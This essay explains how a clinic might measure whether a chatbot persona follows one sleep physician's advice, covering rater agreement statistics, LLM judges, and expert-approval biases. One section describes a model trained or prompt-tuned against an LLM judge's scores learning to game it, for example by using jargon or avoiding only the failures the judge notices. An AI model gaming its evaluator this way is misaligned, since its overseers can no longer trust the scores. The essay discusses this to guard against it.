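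Three of the four judges scored each session. The researchers rotated them using a balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of judges overlaps equally often. Vale's staff could do the same with four raters, A, B, C and D, and 60 replies. There are four possible trios, and each would score 15 replies. Every rater would then score 45 replies and share 30 with each of the others. If D were harsher than the rest, the staff could see it by comparing scores on the shared replies. If A and B scored one half of the replies and C and D the other, the staff couldn't tell a harsh pair of raters from a bad batch of replies.

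Each group of judges also scored 20 sessions of the other therapy, and no judge knew the study's design. Vale's staff should likewise mix the persona's replies with replies that the same model wrote without the persona and others that Vale wrote herself. A rater who knows that every reply comes from the persona will tend to find Vale's method in them. For the same reason, the staff shouldn't tell raters which version of the persona they are reading, or that the clinic hopes to launch it in the spring.

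Blinded raters can still be swayed by a reply they like. Young and Beck (1980), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, warn that the most serious problem they have seen is a halo effect, where a rater who thinks the therapist is good scores every category high. One precaution is to score all the replies on one item before starting the next. This is tedious, but after checking 45 replies for a sleep diary, a rater is less likely to remember which one had the nice opening.

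Raters probably don't need to be sleep physicians to score adherence. Marino and colleagues trained ten raters who had never done such work, some of them undergraduates. The raters met twice a week for two months to study the manual and practise. They began scoring the real sessions once the group had reached an intraclass correlation (ICC, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.65 on 80 per cent of the items. The group kept meeting weekly, with two randomly paired raters on each session, and its ICC for the total score in the study was 0.88. Scoring competence does take clinical knowledge, because raters have to notice what a reply overlooked. But a sleep physician has her own views about lying awake in bed, so she needs practice in scoring by Vale's manual rather than by those views.

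Raters should have to meet an agreement threshold on each item. Beidas and colleagues planned to require an ICC above 0.60 on every item before their raters could start. Good agreement on the total score can hide an item on which raters are more or less guessing. For Vale, that item would probably be one of the unusual rules, since some of these rarely come up and raters would get little practice on them. The practice set should contain far more of these cases than real patients send. It should include none of the 60 test questions.

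Recalibration meetings address rater drift, a change in raters' standards over time. If raters become more lenient between March and June, an unchanged persona will appear to improve. The staff can detect this by mixing a few March replies into the June batch without telling the raters. At the meetings, raters can discuss disputed replies and clarify the manual, but the staff should calculate agreement from the scores given before the discussion, since a persuasive rater can sway the others' scores.

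It also helps to find out where a disagreement starts. In *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018) asked experts to score the competence of six therapists and to judge specific things the therapists had done. Experts who disagreed with the consensus about what a therapist had done also gave competence scores that differed more from the others. If one of Vale's raters gives a reply 2 for competence and another gives it 5, the staff should first ask whether both noticed that the patient snores.

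### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters, A and B, read 60 of the persona's answers and predict whether Vale would endorse each one.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| **A says no** | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| **Total** | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Raters A and B agree on 46 of 60 answers, or 77 per cent. Because both say yes most of the time, they would often agree even if neither had read the answers. If A said yes to 44 answers at random and B to 42, they would on average both say yes to 44 × 42 / 60 = 30.8 answers and both say no to 16 × 18 / 60 = 4.8, for a total of 35.6 agreements by chance.

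Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the observed agreement is 46/60 = 0.767 and the chance agreement is 35.6/60 = 0.593, so kappa is 0.173 / 0.407, or about 0.43. This means the raters agreed on 10.4 more answers than expected by chance, out of a possible 24.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The estimate is rough because there are only 60 answers, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.69.

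Kappa depends heavily on how unevenly the ratings split between yes and no. Suppose the persona improves, and both raters now say yes to 44 answers and no to 2, with 7 yeses from A alone and 7 from B alone. They still agree on 46 out of 60, but each says yes 51 times, so chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.08. The raters may be no worse than before, but the sample now has so few bad answers that it hardly tests whether they can recognise one. The staff should report the whole table alongside kappa and add some answers they know are poor.

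Ordinary kappa has two inconvenient limits. It compares two raters at a time, and it counts every disagreement as equally bad, so that on Vale's three-point items a 0 against a 2 is no worse than a 1 against a 2. (A weighted version fixes the second problem.) Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, avoids both:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

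The observed disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same answer. The expected disagreement is the average difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. For yes-or-no judgements, the difference is 0 if the two scores match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared distance, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

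In the original table, A and B disagree on 14 of the 60 answers, a rate of 0.233. The pool of 120 judgements holds 86 yeses and 34 noes, and two judgements drawn from it differ with probability 2 × 86 × 34 / (120 × 119) = 0.410. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.233/0.410, which again comes to 0.43. The two coefficients are usually close when two raters say yes about equally often. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits the rota in which one of four raters sits out each time.

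### The intraclass correlation

For scores with more steps, such as Vale's competence scale from 0 to 6, therapy researchers mostly use the ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from the raters, either because some are harsher than others or because they disagree about particular replies. In symbols, with V for variance:

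ICC (absolute agreement) = V(replies) / [V(replies) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

ICC (consistency) = V(replies) / [V(replies) + V(residual)]

The second formula, which measures consistency, leaves out differences in how harshly raters score. Suppose rater A gives five replies 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives the same replies 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. B always scores two points higher, so the residual is 0. The variance between replies is 2.5 and the variance between raters is 2, which makes consistency 1 but absolute agreement only 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. If the clinic treats 4 as a pass, A passes one reply and B passes three.

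Consistency is enough if the same raters score two versions of the persona and the clinic only wants to know which did better. The clinic needs absolute agreement if there is a pass mark, or if different raters score different replies.

An ICC can also describe either one rater's score or the average of several. For an average of k raters, you divide the rater and residual variances by k, because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. With the same scores from A and B, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.56 for a single rater and 0.71 for their average. Papers sometimes give the averaged figure most prominently, so a clinic that plans to use one rater needs to look for the single-rater figure.

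Verbal labels such as "excellent" don't help in comparing studies, because studies define them differently. Marino and colleagues follow a convention that calls 0.75 and above excellent, whereas Yirmiya and colleagues use the word only for values above 0.90.

### What trained raters achieve

Roth, Myles-Hooton and Branson (2019), in *Judging clinical competence using structured observation tools*, measured how well raters agree when they work alone, as most do in practice. Their six raters were clinical psychologists whose jobs included teaching on a cognitive behavioural therapy course and marking trainees' recordings. Each scored the same 25 recordings on the CTS-R, a revised version of Young and Beck's scale. The single-rater ICC for absolute agreement was 0.424, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.62. It was 0.394 on a newer scale for the same therapy and 0.272 on a scale for general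 therapeutic skills.

Differences in strictness explain little of this disagreement. Strictness doesn't affect the correlation between two raters' scores, and on the CTS-R that correlation averaged only 0.44, hardly better than the ICC. So the raters mostly disagreed about which sessions were good. When the researchers asked them to explain their scores, they found that if a therapist used a skill well at one point and badly at another, one rater might score the average and another the best or worst moment. Raters also disagreed about techniques that the therapist had set up properly but aimed at a side issue, which some marked high and others low. This second disagreement would also arise over the reply that told the thriller reader to carry on reading.

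One rater agreed poorly with all the others. She was a temporary staff member who hadn't been through the course's marker training and checks. Without her, the ICC on the CTS-R rose to 0.516, which suggests the training helped, though one person is weak evidence.

Yirmiya and colleagues reported far better figures for their mentalization scale. Seventeen coders rated 126 sessions, 104 with groups and 22 with individual patients. When three raters' scores were averaged, the ICC for the total score was 0.91 for group sessions and 0.98 for individual ones. The single-rater ICCs, which are the fair comparison with Roth's 0.424, were 0.76 for groups and 0.95 for individuals. For the separate domains in group sessions, the single-rater ICCs were only 0.49 to 0.63.

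Part of the success may come from how much the sessions differed, because ICCs rise with the spread of scores even if the raters are no more precise. The individual sessions' total scores had almost twice the spread of the group sessions'. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a typical error for a single rater of about 0.3 of a point for both kinds of session, so the wider spread explains almost all of the difference between the ICCs of 0.76 and 0.95. Roth's recordings all came from trainees, whose skills probably covered a narrow range, which would have lowered the ICC for those recordings.

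The coders also had more in common than Roth's. All had basic training in the therapy, and most were certified therapists. They had attended the same seven-hour workshop, led by Anthony Bateman, a co-founder of the treatment and an author of the study, and had practised on two recordings. The scale's broad domains may also have helped. We can't tell from two studies how much each of these mattered, especially as Roth's raters had spent years marking together.

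Neither result is unusual. Roth and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies of the cognitive therapy scale and its variants, in which ICCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 with a median of 0.65. Rating a persona is easier in some ways, because raters can reread a short written reply. But a short reply also gives them less evidence than a 50-minute session, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Roth and colleagues conclude that scores as unreliable as theirs can still give a trainee useful feedback, but shouldn't alone decide whether the trainee is competent to practise. A clinic could reasonably apply the same rule to a persona. Its builder can use one rater's comments to decide what to fix next, but the clinic needs more evidence than that to decide whether patients may use it.

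### How many raters are enough

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to average several. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts how much this helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k similar raters is

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Starting from Roth's 0.424, two raters give 0.60, three give 0.69 and five give 0.79. To find the number needed for a given R, rearrange the formula:

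k = R × (1 − r) / [r × (1 − R)]

A common target for reliability is 0.8. That gives 0.8 × 0.576 / (0.424 × 0.2), or 5.4, so the clinic needs six raters, whose average would have a reliability of 0.82. The number of raters needed depends on the estimate of r, and the ends of Roth's confidence interval would give three or twelve.

The prediction is reasonably accurate in practice. The formula predicts 0.86 for two raters, based on Yirmiya's single-rater figure of 0.76 for group sessions, and the researchers got 0.84 when they recalculated with two randomly chosen raters.

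Six raters are practical for a persona because replies are quick to score. At five minutes a reply, six people could each score the same 60 replies in 30 hours total. Using six raters would take too much time for therapy sessions, each of which took Yirmiya's coders between one and two hours.

The clinic may not need six raters, because the target of 0.8 applies to the score of a single reply. If the staff only want the persona's average over all 60 replies, most of the random errors will cancel, and they might do better to pay for two or three raters and more questions. A rater's general leniency won't cancel, because it pushes all of that rater's scores in the same direction. Averaging also won't fix a badly written item. If "one change of habit" is so vague that raters interpret it differently, the clinic should rewrite the item before hiring anyone.

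### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Raters who train together often make the same mistakes, and adding more of them then makes the average rating steadier but no more accurate.

Roth and colleagues describe two trials in which this may have happened. In a depression trial that Sona Dimidjian and colleagues published in 2006, two raters belonged to the research team and the third was an outside expert. The team's raters had an ICC of 0.94, but it fell to 0.47 when the outsider was included, although all three were highly expert in the therapy and had trained others in it. Neil Jacobson and Eric Gortner reported a more extreme case in 2000. They chose two outside raters for their expertise and independence, and compared them with each other and with an inside rater. The ICCs ranged from 0.01 to 0.08.

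The outsiders weren't necessarily right, and in the second case they can't both have been, because they barely agreed with each other. But the ICC of 0.94 showed only that two colleagues had come to share a reading of the scale, perhaps including unwritten conventions, and not that any competent judge would have given those scores.

Vale's raters could do the same. At a monthly meeting they argue about the audiobook, decide to take the point off, and apply that decision from then on. Their agreement goes up, but nobody has asked Vale. If she would have approved of the audiobook, as she might have, all the raters now make the same mistake every time. A mistake about one of her unusual rules would be more serious. If the person running the training has misunderstood when Vale lets older patients get up, the raters will learn that misunderstanding and their ICC will still be high.

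Bringing in an outsider, as in those trials, helps expose this. The staff can give the manual to someone who has never attended a meeting and have her score 20 of the replies. If she agrees with the team much less than its members agree with one another, they are probably relying on habits that the manual doesn't describe. They can write those habits down and show them to Vale. Vale can also read the replies herself and judge whether they match what she would say, whereas two experts in a school of therapy can disagree indefinitely about what counts as good practice.

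## Using language models as raters

Vale can't read every reply herself, and six trained raters need 30 hours to score 60 of them. The clinic would have to pay for those hours again whenever the builder changed the prompt. Many developers instead use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's answers. Huang and colleagues, who built a judge for therapy chatbots, estimate that using it to score 17,920 conversations cost about $576, or three cents each. At that price the clinic could afford to score every reply, though the scores would be useful only if they were accurate.

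### One rating, step by step

According to one item on Vale's scale, a patient who snores loudly and wakes gasping needs an apnoea test before anything else. Suppose the persona answers such a patient with three paragraphs about reading by a dim light, and adds at the end that he should book a sleep test.

Software first sends the judge the patient's question, the persona's reply, the item with a description of each score, and the relevant page of the manual. It doesn't tell the judge which version of the persona wrote the reply. The judge then follows a fixed order, taken from the most successful prompt that Pillai and colleagues tried. It copies one or two passages that bear on the item, or returns an empty list if there are none. Next it assesses whether those passages meet the criterion, and finally it gives a score. Here it should copy the sentence about the sleep test, note that the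 test comes last rather than first, and give a 1.

The model should quote the reply before scoring it, because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. That way the quotation can affect the score, whereas an explanation written after the score tends to justify it. Quotations also let a person check the rating in seconds. Models sometimes invent quotations, so the software should search the reply for each one and reject the rating if any is missing.

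Finally, the staff compare the judge's scores, item by item, with the scores trained people gave the same replies. The people have to finish scoring before they see the judge's scores, or those scores will sway them.

### How closely a judge matches clinicians

Huang and colleagues made this comparison on 116 ten-turn conversations between simulated patients and seven chatbots. Two licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy, both co-authors of the paper, gave 993 ratings without knowing which model had played the therapist. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose prompt included the rating scale and sample remarks for each skill.

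Both practitioners scored the same 23 conversations, and the table gives Krippendorff's alpha as a measure of their agreement. It then gives two rank correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores order the conversations.

| Skill | Alpha, two clinicians | Rank correlation, two clinicians | Rank correlation, judge and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
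| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Focusing on key thoughts | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Application of techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | Left out |
| Guided discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | Left out |

Across the nine skills for which the judge's correlation with the clinicians is available, it averages 0.56, compared with 0.61 between the clinicians themselves. The judge therefore agreed with the clinicians almost as closely as they agreed with each other, though 23 conversations give only a rough estimate of agreement between clinicians. For guided discovery, for example, the 95 per cent interval for alpha runs from below zero to 0.68.

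The researchers left out the last two skills because the clinicians' ratings of them agreed so poorly. That makes sense for a reliable score, but those skills, guided discovery and the application of techniques, are central to cognitive therapy. The judge was also weakest on agenda-setting, another distinctive part of this therapy. Vale's staff could easily end up with a similar judge, one that is reliable on everything except the rules that distinguish her advice from other people's.

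A rank correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. When three models scored the same 30 conversations by an untrained chatbot on a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.19 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.31 from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.44 from o3-mini. A pass mark of 0.4 therefore means little until the clinic has chosen a judge, and if it switched judges halfway through the year, the shift in scores would look like a change in the persona.

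Huang and colleagues then ran their judge on 133 recorded sessions with human counsellors, which other people had already labelled as good or bad. The good sessions averaged 0.41 and the bad ones 0.13, a clear separation. But the judge was meant to measure fidelity to cognitive therapy, and the recordings are of motivational interviewing, a different method of counselling. Its scores apparently depended a good deal on general counselling skill. A judge of Vale's method that behaved this way would give high marks to any sensible doctor, whether or not they used the method.

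### Training a model on a judge's scores

Researchers can also use a cheap judge's scores to train the model it rates. Huang and colleagues had a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, hold several conversations with each simulated patient, and the judge scored every one. Training then made the chatbot more likely to talk as it had in the higher-scoring conversations. Afterwards the two clinicians rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, again without knowing which were which. The average score they gave rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the judge's from 0.16 to 0.59.

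Training the chatbot on the judge's scores risks rewarding responses that score well without being better therapy. If Claude gave higher scores to responses containing the phrase "automatic thought", the chatbot would learn to use it constantly, which would raise its score without improving the therapy.

The human ratings suggest that the judge was not simply giving higher scores for jargon, since the clinicians saw almost exactly the same improvement. A clinician who had no part in the project scored ten conversations of each kind, and the averages were 0.19 and 0.69. The researchers also tested the effect of jargon directly by rewriting 320 sessions to contain more than three times as many cognitive-therapy terms. The judge's average fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the replies longer didn't raise the score either.

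There is weak evidence that the judge and the clinicians diverged on safety after training. Both also recorded four kinds of failure, such as not responding to a patient in crisis. Before training, both found a failure rate of 0.38. After training, the judge found 0.13 and the clinicians found 0.20. With 20 conversations, this difference could easily be chance, but you would also expect it if the chatbot had partly learned to avoid the failures that the judge notices.

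Leaving the safety penalty out of the training score did more obvious damage. The score added up the nine skills, for a maximum of 9, and subtracted 0.1 for each safety failure. In a separate run without that small penalty, the judge's skill average still rose to 0.53, but the failure rate rose to 0.43. If Vale's builder trained the persona only on her unusual rules, it might likewise always include the dim light but often omit the apnoea test.

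People who score with the same scale as the judge can't reveal a fault in the scale. If the scale rewards a therapist for announcing an agenda the patient doesn't need, the clinicians and the judge will both award the points.

Builders can run into these problems without training a model. Huang and colleagues also had software rewrite the chatbot's prompt in response to the judge's scores, and this alone raised the judge's average from 0.20 to 0.47. No clinician rated the rewritten version. Vale's builder does much the same by hand when she edits the prompt, reruns the judge and keeps whichever version scored higher. After twenty rounds, a high score from that judge is weak evidence of faithfulness. The staff should therefore set aside some questions and some human raters that she never uses for tuning.

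### Real sessions, and how to divide up the work

Pillai and colleagues scored hour-long sessions between therapists and people with psychosis, which are harder material than ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. Each transcript had about 180 turns. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the sessions on the 60 items of the CTS-Psy. Both rated ten of the 30, and their agreement on those ten had a kappa of 0.71.

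The judges were three models that a clinic can run on its own computers, so transcripts never leave the building. The researchers varied how many items the judge scored at once, and whether it gave the score or the evidence first. In a third procedure, a second model criticised each rating, and the judge could then revise it. The table shows kappa between each judge and the supervisors for some combinations.

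| Judge | 60 items at once, evidence first | Six items at a time, score first | Six items at a time, evidence first | Six items at a time, evidence first, then criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Scoring items in small groups helped Qwen a great deal, made no difference to the larger Gemma model and slightly hurt the smaller one. Asking the judges for evidence first helped all three when they scored six items at a time, though by very different amounts. A round of criticism made every judge in the table worse, but the highest kappa in the study, 0.50, came from the larger Gemma model scoring all 60 items at once with a round of criticism. Vale's staff therefore can't copy one arrangement from the study and have to try a few on replies that people have already scored.

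Pillai and colleagues chose Qwen, given six items at a time and asked for evidence first. They picked this setup from 45 combinations using the same 30 sessions that produced its kappa of 0.46, so its kappa on new sessions would probably be a little lower. They also measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often the judge is right when the supervisors gave a 1 and how often it is right when they gave a 0. A judge that always gave the same answer would get 0.5. Qwen got 0.87 on social skills training but only 0.53 to 0.55 on collaboration, feedback and guided discovery.

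### Correcting the judge's average

A mediocre judge can still help to estimate an average. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 replies from the persona and wants to know what share would pass. The judge scores them all and passes 82 per cent. Trained raters score 100 of them, picked at random. The judge passes 80 of those 100 and the raters pass 71, so the judge is too lenient by 9 percentage points. Subtracting 9 from 82 gives a corrected estimate of 73 per cent.

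This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and his colleagues published in 2023:

corrected average = judge's average on the unrated replies + average of (human score − judge's score) on the replies both scored

(In the example the judge's average covers all 1,000 replies, which makes almost no difference.) The method also gives a margin of error. With N replies scored by the judge and n scored by both, the variance of the estimate is roughly

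Var(judge's scores) / N + Var(human score − judge's score) / n

The first term is tiny, because the judge can score as many replies as you like. The second depends on how much the judge's errors vary from reply to reply, so the judge saves human work only if it is fairly accurate. If it wrongly passed 13 of the 100 replies and wrongly failed 4, the margin would be about 8 points either way, hardly better than the 9 points from the raters' 100 scores alone. If it wrongly passed 5 and made no other mistakes, the margin would be 5 points, and people alone would have to score about 300 replies to match that.

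Pillai and colleagues used the method on 288 sessions that no supervisor had rated. The correction for their chosen judge was only 0.01, whereas the larger Gemma model, when it gave its score first, had overstated the share of items that therapists got right by 0.24 to 0.28. A small correction doesn't mean that the individual ratings are right. The chosen judge's errors in the two directions happened to balance, but it still disagreed with the supervisors often enough to have a kappa of 0.46.

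The human raters must score a random sample of the replies the clinic wants to know about. They need a new sample when the persona changes, because the judge's leniency can change too, especially if the builder has been tuning the persona to the judge. A single overall correction can hide a large error on a rare item, so Vale's staff would need enough human scores on the dim-light rule to correct that item separately.

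Researchers can check whether a judge can tell two treatments apart without using human ratings. Pillai and colleagues ran their judge on 102 sessions from a separate randomised trial, 57 of cognitive behavioural therapy and 45 of supportive contact. One therapist had delivered both, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better therapist. It scored the cognitive behavioural therapy sessions higher on all five of the specific skills, and the difference was statistically significant on all but guided discovery. But supportive contact is a very different treatment, so this result doesn't show whether a judge could do the harder job of telling Vale's advice from that of another good sleep physician.

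### Scoring a persona in pieces

A single overall score can also hide a role-playing chatbot's lapses in character. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh et al., 2025) gives the example of a model told to be neither introverted nor extroverted and to write an essay about its day. One essay describes an uneventful day of work, a walk and a few conversations. Another swings between delight at seeing friends and a wish to be left alone. Both essays would get a neutral score overall, but only the first is in character.

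Their method splits a text into sentences and has a judge, GPT-4o, score each from 1 to 5 on the trait in question, after dropping sentences that reveal nothing about it. Accuracy is then the share of sentences whose score falls in the right range. A second measure captures whether the sentences agree with one another:

internal consistency = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the sentence scores) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

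Four sentences that all score 3 have a standard deviation of 0 and a consistency of 1. Sentences scoring 1, 1, 5 and 5 also average 3, but their standard deviation is 2, so their consistency is 0. A third measure compares how much scores vary when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

To check the judge, six people ranked the sentences in 250 pairs by how strongly they showed the trait. Their rankings matched the judge's fairly well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.76. Across models and personas, sentence-level accuracy correlated at 0.91 with the older whole-text measure, so the two measures usually agree. They disagreed mostly on personas with unflattering traits, such as closed-mindedness, where a text could pass as a whole and still contain sentences that contradicted the persona.

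GPT-4o also slipped more often when playing people low in a trait. It got 82 per cent of sentences right in interviews and 43 per cent in social media posts, compared with 98 and 95 per cent when playing people high in a trait, such as agreeable or conscientious people. Shin and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and pleasant pulls them towards traits that people like. The interview questions also contained words tied to the trait, which probably raised the interview scores. A test question that mentions reading in bed could prompt Vale's persona in the same way and make it look more faithful than it is.

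Sentences are an awkward unit for judging advice because one often depends on the next. "Stay in bed" may be right only if it is followed by "unless you wake up gasping". For Vale, the natural unit is a recommendation together with its conditions. A judge could list every recommendation in a reply and mark each as hers, compatible with hers, or forbidden. This would identify replies that are mostly harmless tips with only one line of Vale's advice.

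The other way to break up a score is by aspect. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores a reply on its purpose, how it relates to the other person, and its style of language. For each dimension, the judge model chooses between a description that fits the persona, one that is neutral and one that doesn't fit. The score is the average of the probabilities the model assigns to the three fitting descriptions.

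Their hardest test set pairs each persona and its reply with two near misses. In one case, a friend congratulates an agreeable woman on finishing her book. The right reply thanks him warmly for his support. One near miss, written for an extrovert, also thanks him but suggests dinner and drinks. A judge succeeds only if it scores the right match above both near misses.

Judges that gave one overall score from 1 to 5 did badly. Llama-3.1 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 45 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for people on a sample. Many near misses got high marks because they were fluent and suited the situation. The three-dimension method raised Llama-3.1's success rate from 4 to 60 per cent and Qwen2.5's from 37 to 68 per cent.

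These figures understate how well overall scoring works, because the test counts a tie as a failure and a judge with only five possible scores often gives two replies the same one. On the easier test set, the published results imply that Llama gave both replies the same score in about 31 per cent of pairs. If a tie earns half a mark, GPT-5.4 scores 79 per cent on the hard comparisons, against 81 per cent for Qwen with the new method. Llama still improves, from 58 to 76 per cent.

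The three dimensions may not account for most of the improvement either. Qwen did worse when it was simply told to consider them before giving an overall score. When it scored just one dimension using probabilities, it succeeded about 62 per cent of the time, and averaging all three added only six points. Much of the improvement probably comes from scoring with probabilities, which rarely produce ties, instead of whole numbers. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which is easiest with models you can download.

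Two of the three dimensions concern manner, so they suit a fictional character better than a physician. Vale's staff could use the same method with different questions, such as what the reply mentioned first, what it recommended and what it left out. Nobody seems to have tried this with a real expert.

### Whether a judge can know one expert's mind

The staff may also want to ask the judge, without a rating scale, whether Vale would endorse a reply, particularly when the manual doesn't settle the matter, as with the audiobook.

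Models have done poorly on a similar task. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and judged which proposal in each pair was better. They discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test includes only the judgements they were highly confident in. An experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

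With 92 pairs, Fable 5's score could be off by about ten points. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* also objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might well help both. The test also doesn't measure what Vale's staff need. Discussion turns the labels into a consensus and removes individual researchers' quirks, so a model could match the consensus perfectly and still be wrong about any one researcher.

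Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, come closer to asking about particular people. They had models choose between possible next steps for the research in 19 machine-learning papers, then compared the choices with the authors' own. The models often preferred other steps, such as scaling the work up or making it more general. Most of the differences remained when the researchers framed the question around what the authors would prefer. Several models shared some of these preferences. If models also share preferences about medical advice, the persona and its judge could both fill a gap in the manual with the standard advice on insomnia, and the judge would accept the persona's mistake. Adding more judges wouldn't help if they all shared the preference.

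A judge can do better if it learns from the person's own ratings. *TIGER* (2026) describes judges that were each trained on one researcher's ratings of research ideas. Two of the researchers were people with PhD-level training, and three were language models. Each judge then predicted which of two ideas a given researcher had rated higher. The judges trained on the two people's own ratings were right 77 per cent of the time for the first person and 80 per cent for the second. Judges trained on the language models' ratings were right about the two people only 46 to 67 per cent of the time.

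But each person's judge was also right about the other person 75 per cent of the time, so training on the right person added only about two percentage points in one case and five in the other. The judges had mostly learned what the two people had in common, which could easily be mistaken for knowledge of one of them.

Vale's staff can check whether a judge has learned Vale's own preferences by training or prompting one judge with a few hundred of Vale's ratings and another with a colleague's ratings, then comparing how well each predicts Vale's verdicts on new replies. If the first is right 80 per cent of the time and the second 79, the first has mostly learned what sleep physicians like in general.

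## Asking the real expert

Every score so far, including one from a judge trained on Vale's ratings, only predicts what she would think. The manual is an interviewer's account of her method. The raters apply their own reading of that account, and the LLM judge imitates the raters. A mistake in the manual carries through to every score, and only Vale can point it out.

The other scores are therefore substitutes for the expert's verdict. Her verdict can still be a poor record of what she thinks, because she may be in a hurry or favor a well-written draft. The staff can ask her to answer each question before seeing the persona's reply, to approve or reject the reply, or to choose among several replies without knowing who wrote them.

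### Answering first

Vale reads the patient's message and writes what she would tell him without seeing the persona's answer, so it can't influence hers. Somebody then compares the two. The drawback is that 60 questions would take her five hours, at five minutes an answer.

Somebody also has to decide whether two answers match. *AI University* (2025), which describes a learning assistant for engineering students, used a professor's answers as the key. An LLM judge picked whichever model's response was closer to the professor's in wording, order of ideas and examples. That may suit a course where students need to learn the lecturer's terms, but it's a bad test of advice, since "stay in bed" and "don't stay in bed" share most of their words. The test for Vale should again compare each recommendation together with its conditions.

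A single answer from Vale also doesn't show what else she would accept. She might tell the nearly blind patient to listen to the radio, and a strict comparison would mark the persona wrong for suggesting an audiobook. The staff can ask her in advance which alternatives she would accept and which she would refuse to recommend, but she won't think of all of them.

### Approving a draft

Approval is quicker, and it works for the audiobook because Vale can say yes to it. But people who review AI drafts approve a lot of things they shouldn't.

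PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the experiment closest to Vale's situation, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

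Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

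These were mistakes about facts. Vale would be judging whether a reply matches her own opinion, which she knows better than anyone, but she has no X-ray to check herself against if she drifts towards the draft. The evidence on matters of interpretation isn't reassuring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label the themes in 200 quotations from community conversations about COVID-19 vaccination. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others worked unaided. The researchers then graded GPT-4's own labels against each group's majority labels, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found.

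GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided key and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same. For one theme, health education and support, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how often they adopted them. The suggestions didn't save time, but people who saw them felt more confident in their answers. Crowdworkers have no settled views on how to label these quotations, so Vale would probably be swayed less than they were. But a clinic that measured fidelity by approval alone could see a similar jump without any improvement in the persona.

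Asking Vale to explain her approval offers limited protection. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then give their reasons. In four trials per person, Wu secretly replaced the chosen response with the rejected one before asking for reasons. Participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps. One person had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected response, which confused Lucifer with the planet itself, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

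People can mistake altered answers for their own, even on moral questions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick paper survey that reversed two of each person's answers. 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. So Vale could approve a reply she would never have given, and give a good reason for it.

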